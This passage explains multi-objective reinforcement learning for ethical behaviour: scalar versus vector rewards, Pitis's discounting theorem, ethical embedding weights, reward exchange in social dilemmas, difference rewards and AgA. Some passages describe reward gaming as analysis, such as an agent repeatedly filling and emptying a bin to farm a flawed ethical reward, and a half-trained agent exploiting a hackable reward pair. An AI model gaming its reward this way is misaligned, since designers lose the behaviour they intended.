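Some researchers think a designer should never reduce several objectives to a single reward. The dispute took shape around *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of a *scalar* reward, meaning a single number at each step. Silver and colleagues argued that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases and preferred a general method.

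*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, argues that scalar rewards cannot account for some aspects of both biological and artificial intelligence. It adds that a scalar reward would be a poor basis for systems that respect human values, even if it did produce intelligent behaviour, and calls for agents that keep their objectives separate. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley brought the dispute to AI safety researchers in a post on the Alignment Forum.

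The Craftax study partly supports each side. The per-episode agent used a standard algorithm to learn from a single number at every step, and it followed a rule that no weighted sum can express. But the number depended on everything the agent had done so far in the episode. To calculate it, the researchers had to keep separate totals for the score and the violations, and the agent had to see both totals to act on it.

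Rules that apply to averages are harder to turn into a single reward. Under "maximise the smaller of the two averages", the courier should take the shortcut on 37.5 per cent of days. No reward for individual trips can make that mixture the only best policy, because the mixture's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards for the shortcut and the detour. If the mixture is best, then always taking the shortcut or always taking the detour must be equally good. A designer could still use a single reward by treating a whole month as one episode and rewarding the courier at the end for keeping the two totals balanced. This would work if the courier could remember the month so far.

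A single number can represent much more than a weighted sum of the objectives, provided the agent's state records whatever the rule for combining them depends on. This seems a fair point in favour of Silver and colleagues. But keeping the objectives separate still makes the agent's choices easier to explain, and lets a designer try a different trade-off on the same records.

### Objectives with different discount rates

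Combining objectives can require a "non-Markovian" reward, one that depends on the history as well as on the present state and action, even when no single objective requires one. Pitis (2023) shows this for objectives that discount the future at different rates, in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

Pitis's example is an agent that chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the play objective has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. We can add up the value of each plan under the two objectives.

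| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table. An agent that serves both itself and others could easily have this problem, for example if a courier cares mainly about today's earnings while the neighbours care about the state of the street for years.

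Pitis proves that this is more than a quirk of the numbers. The theorem rests on four premises:

- **Consistent choice under risk.** Each objective, and the combination, ranks uncertain prospects in line with the standard axioms of expected utility.
- **Consistency over time.** What an objective, or the combination, favours today for tomorrow is what it will still favour when tomorrow comes.
- **Pareto indifference.** If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
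- **No special pleading.** The method has to work for any set of objectives that meet the first two premises, including ones with different discount factors, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

If there are at least three policies and none is a mixture of the other two, no combination satisfies all four premises. The proof uses two older results. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that consistent choice under risk and Pareto indifference imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. The second result is that consistency over time implies that each value equals today's reward plus a discount factor times tomorrow's value.

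Now compare two plans that start with the same action and differ only from tomorrow onwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans in tomorrow's values for the two objectives. Today's rewards cancel, so the combined difference today is

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

But the combination also has to be consistent over time, with some discount factor γ of its own, so the same difference must equal

γ × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

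The two expressions can agree for all values of D₁ and D₂ only if γ₁ = γ = γ₂, which is impossible with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, work and play start with equal weights, and a day later their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so work now counts 1.8 times as much relative to play. After two days the ratio is 3.24, and after five it is about 19. On the second day, starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as it planned.

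In practice, the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective. Once the state includes those numbers, an ordinary learner can again train on a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. Pitis takes the theorem to show that the usual scalar approach is insufficient, but this fix still uses a scalar reward, with memory added to the state.

It also has the odd consequence that today's preferences govern the agent permanently, however much people's wishes change later. Pitis therefore suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which lets the weights drift back towards their current values. In a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day off, a slow drift has it play once, work for 50 days, and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, so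 taking later preferences into account reduces its value by very little.

A designer could instead reject one of the premises. If everyone used the same discount factor, fixed weights would work. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct one that a designer could apply to everybody. The premise of dynamic consistency can also be disputed, and historical discounting is designed to give up a little of it.

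Differences in belief can also shift the weights. Critch considers two owners who share a machine and disagree about how the world works. Critch proves that if neither owner could do better without the other doing worse, each judged by their own beliefs, the machine must shift its priorities towards whoever predicts its observations better. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. If it rains, Ann's weight relative to Ben's quadruples. In effect, the two have made a bet that each expected to win. Pitis objects to a later version of this scheme, by Desai, Critch and Russell, because it serves people badly when the machine knows more than its owners. If the machine has good reason to think there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, it could tell Ann and Ben so before they stake their influence on the weather.

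## Setting the weight so that the best policy is the ethical one

A designer who wants the neighbours' interests to come first can make the courier take the detour by raising the weight far enough. Ethical embedding is a method for calculating that weight in advance instead of finding it by trial and error. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for one agent and one moral value.

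### From a moral value to a reward

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe a moral value in two parts. One is a list of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or requires an action. The other is a score from −1 to 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is. They include the scores because some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, and a list of norms can't express that. The ethical reward for an action is then

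ethical reward = praise − number of norms broken

where praise is the action's score if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. An action that is blameworthy but still permitted therefore costs the agent nothing.

A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns the most praise possible. Among the ethical policies, the designer wants the one with the highest return on the agent's own task. This gives ethics strict priority over the task, and the designer tries to make an ordinary learner follow that priority by training it on a weighted sum of the ethical and task rewards.

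Adding praise and penalties together is safe only if some policy earns all the praise and breaks no norms. If such a policy exists, any policy that breaks a norm or misses some praise has a lower total. Otherwise, praise can outweigh violations. For example, if the courier can reach two lonely neighbours only by crossing a flowerbed, it might lose 1 point for the flowerbed and gain 2 for the visits, so crossing it earns a higher ethical reward than staying off it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an ethical policy exists, an assumption they compare to the principle that "ought" implies "can".

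### The Public Civility Game

Their example is a small game in which two agents walk to work and one of them finds garbage blocking its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the beginning.

The learning agent gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for every step before that. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent with garbage and 1 for putting it in the bin. Throwing the garbage where nobody is standing neither breaks a norm nor earns praise.

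The method first computes the convex hull, which in this game contains three policies. The last three columns of the table give each policy's combined return at different weights on the ethical reward.

| Policy | Own return | Ethical return | w = 5 | w = 6 | w = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

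The unethical agent throws the garbage aside without regard for anyone. The regimented agent obeys the norm against hitting people but doesn't always use the bin. The ethical agent always uses it.

We can check the agents' own returns using the rewards and the discount factor of 0.7. An agent that takes three steps before it arrives gets −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343, or 4.67. With five steps it gets 0.59. The ethical agent's large loss therefore comes from taking two extra steps at this discount factor. The regimented agent's returns are consistent with taking four steps in half its runs, and using the bin and taking five steps in the other half.

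The next step is to pick out the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical returns. Here they are the ethical policy and the regimented one. The smallest sufficient weight is the one at which they tie:

0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w

so 0.12w = 0.84 and w = 7. Any weight above 7 makes the ethical policy the only best one. The same calculation for the unethical and regimented policies gives 3.24 = 0.62w, or a weight of about 5.2. The agent is therefore unethical below 5.2, regimented between 5.2 and 7, and ethical above 7.

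In general, if the ethical policy has returns (V₀, Vₑ) and its closest rival on the hull has (V₀′, Vₑ′), the weight must exceed

(V₀′ − V₀) / (Vₑ − Vₑ′)

The numerator is what the agent would gain for itself by switching to the rival policy, and the denominator is the ethical return it would lose. If the environment can start in several states, the weight has to be large enough for all of them.

The courier's old routes show why the designer needs the hull. The lane is second-best for the neighbours, and comparing it with the detour gives a weight of 3/5.5, or about 0.55. But at that weight the courier still takes the shortcut. The lane isn't on the hull, so the correct comparison is between the detour and the shortcut, which gives a weight of 6/10, or 0.6.

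Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used Q-learning to train an agent with a weight of 7.1. It learned to use the bin, and its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. At that weight, the ethical policy scores only about 0.01 higher than the regimented one. A simple learner can detect a difference this small in a tiny game, but a designer with a noisier learner would probably want a larger weight.

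### Why a sufficient weight always exists

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if the environment is finite and an ethical policy exists, then for some weight, every policy that maximizes the combined reward is ethical and does as well at the agent's own task as any ethical policy can.

At w = 0, any unethical policy that earns the agent more for itself has a higher total return than the ethical policy. But the ethical policy has a higher ethical return, so raising w helps it more, and at some finite weight it must overtake the unethical one. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so the designer can use the largest weight needed to overtake any of them. Policies that act at random don't require a larger weight, because their returns are averages of the returns of fixed policies.

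With infinitely many policies, there may be no largest required weight. Suppose the courier can shorten the detour by any distance, and shortening it by x metres gains the courier √x points but takes x points from the neighbours. The weight needed to prevent this is √x/x, or 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. However high the designer sets the weight, the courier will still shorten the detour by some small distance.

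The theorem is about the best policy, so it protects people only if the agent finds that policy. Q-learning can find it in a small finite environment with enough training. The theorem also takes the ethical reward as given, so it guarantees only behaviour that is ethical according to that reward. Someone has to make sure that the reward describes what people mean by civility.

### Which objectives now agree

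Above a weight of 7, the best policy for the combined reward is also best for the ethical reward, but the agent's own return falls by 87 per cent, from 4.67 to 0.59. The agent's own reward still favours throwing the garbage, so if someone removed the ethical term and continued training, the agent would have an incentive to go back to doing so.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the result as an environment where behaving ethically is in the agent's best interest. This is true only if "interest" means the combined reward and not the reward for the agent's own task.

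The combined reward and the ethical reward also agree only on which policy is best. An agent that stands still forever loses 1 point per step, for a discounted combined return of about −3.33, and has an ethical return of 0. If it learns to walk to work and throw the garbage aside, its combined return at w = 7.1 rises to 1.12 while its ethical return falls to −0.5. The two rewards are therefore still a hackable pair, and a half-trained agent may behave worse than an untrained one.

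The "ethical environment" of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues has the same street, garbage and bin as the original and differs only in its reward. The town could instead change the street, as it did when it built the courier's footbridge. If it put a bin so close to the agent's path that using it caused no delay, the agent's own return would be 4.67 either way, and any positive weight would make it use the bin. If putting the garbage in the bin opened up a route with only two steps before arrival, the agent's own return would rise to 8.1, and it would use the bin even at a weight of zero. The researchers who developed ethical embedding have considered redesigning the surroundings, but point out that this gets harder as environments become more complex.

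They also have a practical reason for putting everything into one reward. A designer who keeps the objectives separate can use a learner that puts ethics first, but can't make other people do the same when they train their own agents in the environment. With a single combined reward, those agents have no separate ethical objective to ignore.

### Several ranked values

People usually care about more than one moral value. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the method to a ranked list of values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They treat the agent's own task as one more value, called achievement, which can never rank first. An ethical policy is one that does as well as possible on the highest value, uses the next value to break ties, and so on down the list.

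This definition removes the need to assume that a perfect policy exists, because in a finite environment some policy always comes first in the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable positive weights also exist. The proof starts with the two lowest-ranked values and finds a weight that gives priority to the higher one. It then merges the two values into a single reward and repeats the process with the next value up. In practice, the method finds all the weights together by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum subject to limits.

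In the example, a car has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. It gets 14 points for arriving, loses 1 for each step before that, and gets a penalty of 10 for each pedestrian it hits or bump it drives over. Safety ranks above comfort, which ranks above achievement. The pedestrians' movements are partly random.

The relevant part of the convex hull contained 14 policies. A car trained only for its own task scored 10, with penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The ethical policy scored 6 with no penalties, and a Q-learning agent learned it at weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety has the smallest weight despite ranking first because the weights are chosen only to make the ethical policy best in this environment. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning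 for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, the journal version of this work, that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the ranking of the values.

The time the calculation takes rises steeply with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it in the 2023 version, using an artificial grid with one dimension per objective. The table gives average times for a grid with seven squares along each dimension.

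| Objectives | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Computing the convex hull took nearly all of this time. With seven objectives, finding the ethical policy and calculating the weights took about a hundredth of a second. So if people change their minds about the ranking, the designer can reuse the hull and get new weights almost immediately. But 13 of the 64 grids tested took more than ten hours, including almost all those with more than seven objectives.

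### Several agents and a donation box

The researchers also extended the method to several agents in 2023. They wanted each agent's ethical policy to be *dominant*, meaning it is the agent's best policy whatever the others do. The agents could then learn separately.

They tested this in the ethical gathering game, where two agents collect apples on a small grid and each needs ten to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. The agents can also put apples in a donation box or take them out. An agent's own reward is 1 for each apple it gathers, −1 for each apple it donates, and −1 for each step when it has fewer than ten. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple when the box has room, and −1 for taking an apple from the box when the agent already has enough.

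To find the weight, the researchers held one agent to its ethical policy, calculated the weight the other agent needed, and then swapped the agents. With a five-apple box, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so they used 2.6 for both. At that weight, a donation is worth 0.7 × 2.6 − 1 = 0.82 to the agent that makes it.

When agents trained only on their own rewards, the less efficient one failed to collect enough apples in 60 per cent of 50 test runs. With the ethical reward, both agents survived in every run. The efficient agent gathered enough for itself and then donated its surplus to a box, from which the other took apples until it had enough.

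The guarantee requires every agent to have an ethical policy that is best regardless of what the others do. The calculated weight is correct only if the problem also requires just some of the agents to act, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child. Many multi-agent problems do not meet these conditions.

### Approximate versions with deep learning

The exact method needs the convex hull, which is infeasible to compute in large environments. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, replaced this computation with repeated training of neural networks. They used a gathering game with five agents, two of them efficient, on a 16-by-32 grid. Each agent could see only the area around it.

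They first trained the agents at a weight of 10, which they assumed was high enough to produce ethical behaviour, and then at a weight of 0. From the returns, they calculated the weight at which the two sets of policies would tie for each agent. The highest was about 2.5, so they added a small margin and trained again at 2.6. The table shows the total return for each group of agents.

| Weight | Own return, two efficient agents | Own return, other three | Ethical return, all five | Runs in which all survived |
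|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −218 | −1,497 | −0.8 | 0% |
| 2.6 | −263 | −880 | 37.4 | 100% |
| 10 | −303 | −921 | 36.7 | 100% |

Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 2.6 left the efficient agents 44 points worse off in total and the others 617 points better off. The group as a whole did better even by the agents' own rewards, but donating would serve the efficient agents' own interests only if they received a share of what the others gained, as in reward exchange.

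Raising the weight to 10 brought no further ethical benefit and left both groups worse off than at 2.6, which supports looking for the smallest sufficient weight. The search is no longer exact, because neural networks may settle on suboptimal policies. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues therefore give up the theoretical guarantee and judge the result by experiment.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, used a different search. They trained a reference policy with a learner that always puts the ethical reward first. Then they trained agents with a weight halfway between 0 and 10 and compared the agents' ethical return with the reference policy's. If the two were close enough, they tried a lower weight, and otherwise a higher one. Each environment took seven training runs.

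They did this for two versions of the gathering game, each with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ possible states. The search gave a weight of 2.5 for the version with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for the version with four. New agents, trained separately at those weights, all survived in 100 per cent of runs in the first version and 98 per cent in the second. Without the ethical reward, the figures were 10 and 66 per cent.

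The averages do not show that, in the version with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent did worse than under the reference policy. Its average own return was −18.1, compared with −7.9. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others. The efficient agents' ethical returns were slightly higher than under the reference policy, because the ethical reward counts donations but not how long other agents go without enough apples.

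### Near-ties, new environments and wrong rewards

The required weight can be very large when a rival policy is almost as ethical as the best one. Suppose the courier finds a new route that scores (9, 9.9), while the detour still scores (4, 10). To stay on the detour, the courier needs a weight above 5/0.1, or 50. It then gives up 5 points of its own reward to spare the neighbours a loss of 0.1, which is probably more than they would ask.

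The weight is large because the priority rule is strict. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive. They defend it as a requirement for proving guarantees, much as game theorists assume that players always maximise their own payoff. This defence is reasonable for a norm against injuring people but weaker for praiseworthy actions, where doing slightly less may be acceptable.

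Large weights also make learning harder. If the courier's own return counts for a fiftieth as much as the neighbours', noise during learning may hide differences in the courier's return, and the courier may choose a needlessly slow version of the detour.

A weight that is sufficient in one environment may be too small in another. In the donation-box game with two agents, the weight was 2.2 with a box size of one apple, 2.6 with five and 1.9 with fifteen. The weight needed also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the three policies in the Public Civility Game would score about (17, −0.5), (15.5, 0.5) and (15, 1), and a weight just above 1.33 would make the ethical one the best.

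The car example is more worrying. At a weight of 0.55, the car loses 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 point for each step of delay. On a new map where avoiding a pedestrian took six extra steps, the car would get a higher combined return by hitting the pedestrian (ignoring discounting). Repeating the calculation for the new map would give a higher weight, but the designer would have to know that the map had changed. Choosing a much larger weight from the start would give some protection but make learning harder.

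Changes in the units of the ethical reward are less of a problem. If the designer in the two-agent gathering game had given 2.34 points for a donation instead of 0.7, the method would have calculated a different weight and produced the same behaviour. Calculating the weight therefore removes some of the guesswork of setting it by hand, as the researchers did in the Craftax study.

A mistake in the ethical reward itself is harder to deal with. Suppose the civil agent gets 1 point every time it puts garbage in the bin, and the designer forgot that the agent can take it out again. The policy with the highest ethical return may be to fill and empty the bin all day, and the method will raise the weight until the agent does this instead of going to work. The researchers accept that their method can't distinguish a correct ethical reward from an incorrect or malicious one, and recommend that an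 expert in ethics oversee the design of any real application.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also exclude norms that contradict each other. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that in a true moral dilemma every option has good arguments for it, so a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a person would. But norms can also conflict because someone wrote them carelessly, and then one option may be clearly better than the other.

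### Reasons instead of weights

Another approach keeps norms separate from the reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues discuss a 2017 proposal by Arnold and colleagues, in which an agent maximises its reward while satisfying norms written in logic. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer to turn the norms into penalties, which lets them use an ordinary learner.

Reason-based designs develop the idea of separate norms further. The agent has rules that link facts to obligations, and an order of priority for when the rules conflict. For the courier, a flowerbed ahead might be a reason not to cross a garden, and a child in trouble on the other side might be a stronger reason to cross it. A person could teach the courier these rules by correcting its choices in particular cases. The courier would then work out its obligations and choose the quickest route that met them.

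Such a courier would never trample a flowerbed to save time, however much time it could save, because its own reward doesn't affect its obligations. Its designer could therefore use the same rules on a new map without calculating a new weight. The courier could also cite the child as its reason for crossing the garden.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply the reasons and their priorities, and the courier has to recognise the facts they depend on. If it mistakes a flowerbed for a lawn, the rule won't help. A rule that applies only to the next action could also let the courier walk into a situation where every choice breaks an obligation, which a learner with a penalty might have anticipated. The courier would follow a wrong rule as strictly as it would pursue a wrong reward, but the designer could find that rule and correct it without changing the rest.

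## How much reward several agents must share

Weights, penalties and rules determine how one courier treats its neighbours. When several agents learn at once, each agent's best behaviour also depends on what the others do. Sharing their rewards can give the two couriers at the gate a reason to carry the heavy parcel together, which potential-based shaping could not do.

### Social dilemmas and reward exchange

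In a *social dilemma*, each agent can gain by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of farmers who routinely feed antibiotics to their animals. Each farmer profits, but the resistant bacteria that result harm everyone.

Under *reward exchange*, the agents agree in advance that each will keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i then receives

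s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table gives the first agent's reward before and after the exchange.

| Second agent | First agent | Payoffs (first, second) | First agent after exchange | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 |
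|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5, 0 | 5s | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, 5 | 5 − 5s | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5s, so cooperating is better if s is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 − 5s and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is below 0.8. An agent that keeps less than 0.6 of its reward therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Willis and colleagues call this limit the *self-interest level*, the largest share of its reward each agent can keep if sharing the rest is to make cooperation worthwhile.

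When s is between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent does better by doing the opposite of the other. At s = 0.7, defecting against a cooperator gives an agent 3.5 instead of 3, while cooperating with a defector gives it 1.5 instead of 1. In the stable outcomes, one agent cooperates and the other defects, so their total reward is 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated.

### Why part of the reward is enough

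An agent can value the other's reward less than its own and still have no incentive to defect against a cooperator. Defecting gains the agent 2 points and takes 3 from the other, so it stops being worthwhile once the agent counts the other's points at more than two-thirds of its own. With two agents, sharing gives the other's reward a weight of (1 − s)/s relative to the agent's own, which is 1 at s = 0.5 and two-thirds at s = 0.6.

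The same reasoning applies to other social dilemmas in which cooperation always raises the group's total reward. Defecting then reduces the others' combined reward by more than the defector gains, so a weight below 1 is enough to deter it. Once all the agents cooperate equally, none loses reward through the exchange, since each receives as much as it gives.

An agent in a big group may still have to give away a large share of its reward. Suppose each of n people has a dollar to put into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. A contribution costs the giver a dollar and returns 2/n to each person. With reward exchange, contributing pays if s, the share of their own reward that each person keeps, is below 2/n. In a group of four, each person can keep up to half, but in a group of a hundred, only up to 2 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, each person counts any one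 other person's reward slightly less than half as much as their own, because the 98 per cent they give away is split among 99 people.

The number of agents matters less if they can choose who gets a share. Suppose ten households live round a circular canal, and each can gain 2 by dumping waste that takes 3 from the next household. If every household divides its share equally among the nine others, each can keep at most a seventh of its reward before it benefits from dumping, because most of what it gives goes to households that did not affect it. If each gives only to the household upstream, it can keep up to 0.6 of its reward, whatever the size of the canal. Willis and colleagues call the most that agents can keep under such flexible transfers the *general* self-interest level. They found that games which look alike can differ greatly in how hard cooperation becomes as the group grows.

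### Estimating the level in three games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended the measure to games too complex to solve on paper. They used three environments from Melting Pot, a set of test games for groups of learning agents:

- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare.
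- **Clean Up.** Seven agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing.
- **Externality Mushrooms.** Five agents choose between mushrooms that reward the eater, everyone, or everyone except the eater. A fourth kind destroys the ones that reward only the eater.

They first trained a single agent in each game and then added others one at a time, so that the agents could learn the basics before facing a conflict. In Commons Harvest, all five training runs went well with up to four agents. With five or more, the agents stripped the patches, because each bore too little of the loss from overharvesting.

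Willis and colleagues then continued training these selfish agents while lowering s in stages. At first each agent's own reward counted twenty times as much as any one other agent's, and by the end the two counted equally. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps. Starting from selfish agents made the test harder, because they had to abandon habits that had worked well.

To estimate the level, the researchers found the value of s with the highest average group reward and compared the other values with it using Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference. They chose the largest s whose average was not significantly worse, using a p-value threshold of 0.1.

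| Share kept, s | Weight on each other agent | Commons Harvest: group reward | p-value | Clean Up: group reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |

This puts the level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. In both games, agents had to give away most of their reward but could still value their own reward at least twice as highly as any other agent's.

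The Clean Up figure depends on the test's threshold. At the more common 0.05, a share of 0.29 would have passed, raising the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.33.

The estimates also depend on the learning algorithm, so a different algorithm or a longer training run could give a different level for the same game. In Commons Harvest, seven agents rewarded for the group's total still collected less than one agent had on its own. They could have matched it if six of them had stood in a corner, but they never learned to. "Full cooperation" therefore means the best result these agents learned to achieve. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, groups with a share slightly above the estimated level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly.

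Externality Mushrooms has no level because it turned out not to be a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats the kind that rewards everyone benefits later, when others eat the new ones. Eating that kind was the better strategy even for a selfish agent. But when other players were not introduced gradually, the agents almost always ate the selfish kind and never learned this, and sharing their reward did not help.

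In a recording from Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples. Even if the agents kept a quarter of their rewards, such a cleaner would receive 12.5 per cent of the group's total, while the other six would average 14.6 per cent. This assumes that the agents actually hand over the reward. If the exchange exists only in the training formula, the cleaner ends up with no apples.

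### Giving each agent credit for what it changes

When agents share all their rewards, it is hard for each one to learn which rewards it caused. Suppose a hundred couriers each receive the whole town's total as their reward. If one finds a route that adds a point, the gain is hard to distinguish from day-to-day changes in everyone else's work. An agent may also receive a good reward while doing nothing, so it has little chance to discover that working would help.

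Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked how to write a separate reward for each agent so that the group does well when every agent pursues its own. One answer is the *difference reward*, which credits an agent with the group's result minus what the result would have been without it:

D_i = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Suppose three couriers can each cross a narrow bridge or take a lane. A courier in the lane always earns 5 points. A courier on the bridge earns 8 points if alone, 6 if two couriers use it and 4 if all three do. One courier is already on the bridge, another is in the lane, and the third has to choose.

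| Third courier's choice | Own reward | Group total | Total without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 5 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Bridge | 6 | 17 | 13 | 4 |

With only its own reward, the third courier crowds onto the bridge, which raises its reward by 1 and lowers the other courier's by 2. With the difference reward, which is the group's total minus the total without the third courier, it takes the lane. The total without it is 13 whichever route it takes, so any change in its difference reward equals the change in the group's total.

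*COSAC* (2026) calls this property *factoredness*. With the other agents' actions fixed, a change in one agent's action raises that agent's reward if and only if it raises the group's. A team reward also has this property, but the difference reward removes much of the noise as well. If couriers on the other side of town have a good day, both terms of the difference reward rise by the same amount, so the third courier's reward doesn't change.

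Wolpert and Tumer reported early successes in artificial problems such as routing data through a network, but they assumed that the designer can give the agents any rewards. If two couriers use the bridge and one takes the lane, the difference rewards are 4, 4 and 5, which add up to 13 although the group earned 17. The missing 4 points act like a toll that nobody collects. Couriers with their own money at stake might refuse to pay it, whereas reward exchange only moves existing rewards between couriers.

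Factoredness also covers only one agent's change at a time. In the first version of the heavy-parcel example, a courier who waited at the gate alone got nothing. If both couriers are working alone, either one would lower the total by going to the gate without the other, so the difference reward discourages each from going, even though both would earn more if they went together.

The designer also has to work out what would have happened without the agent, which is easy in a simulator and harder elsewhere. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for agents that work on a task together. It scores the joint outcome, scores it again with one agent removed, and credits that agent with the difference. A redundant agent therefore gets no credit. If two agents could each solve the task alone, neither has a reason to keep working, and the task fails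 if both stop.

### Adjusting concern during training

Instead of writing a new reward, a designer can change how the agents learn from the rewards they have. Altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, introduced, does this at every update. A gradient tells a learner how to adjust the numbers that determine its policy. If g_c is the gradient for the group's objective and g collects the gradients for the agents' own objectives, AgA uses

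g_c + λ(g + Hg_c)

The matrix H describes how g_c changes as the policies change. The last term steers learning towards or away from points where g_c is zero, depending on the sign of λ. AgA chooses this sign during training so that the adjustment pulls the agents towards stable points, which are good places for the group to settle, and pushes them away from unstable ones.

Li and colleagues prove that the adjustment turns the update in the right direction near these points, but this does not guarantee that the agents will stay at the group's optimum. When g_c is zero, the λg term remains, so the agents move away from the optimum if any of them could do better for itself.

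In a two-player public goods game where full cooperation earns a total of 3, AgA averaged 2.90 over 50 runs. Training on the group's total alone averaged 2.81, and selfish training averaged 2.32. Each AgA update took 2.7 times as long as a selfish one, but AgA needed only about a third as many updates. In Clean Up with five agents, AgA beat the next-best method by about 56 per cent, though that result comes from only three runs.

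In Clean Up and a similar harvesting game, Li and colleagues also gave AgA a group objective that rewarded equal shares. Only one competing method had the same objective, so some of AgA's lead over the others may come from the objective rather than the adjustment. AgA also beat the method with the same objective, which suggests that the adjustment helped.

AgA trains all the agents together, but an agent that has learned to be generous can later be exploited by a selfish partner. Suppose an agent trained at s = 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma plays against one that shares nothing. The first cooperates, the second defects, and they get 0 and 5 respectively. If they had been bound to exchange half their rewards, each would have received 2.5.

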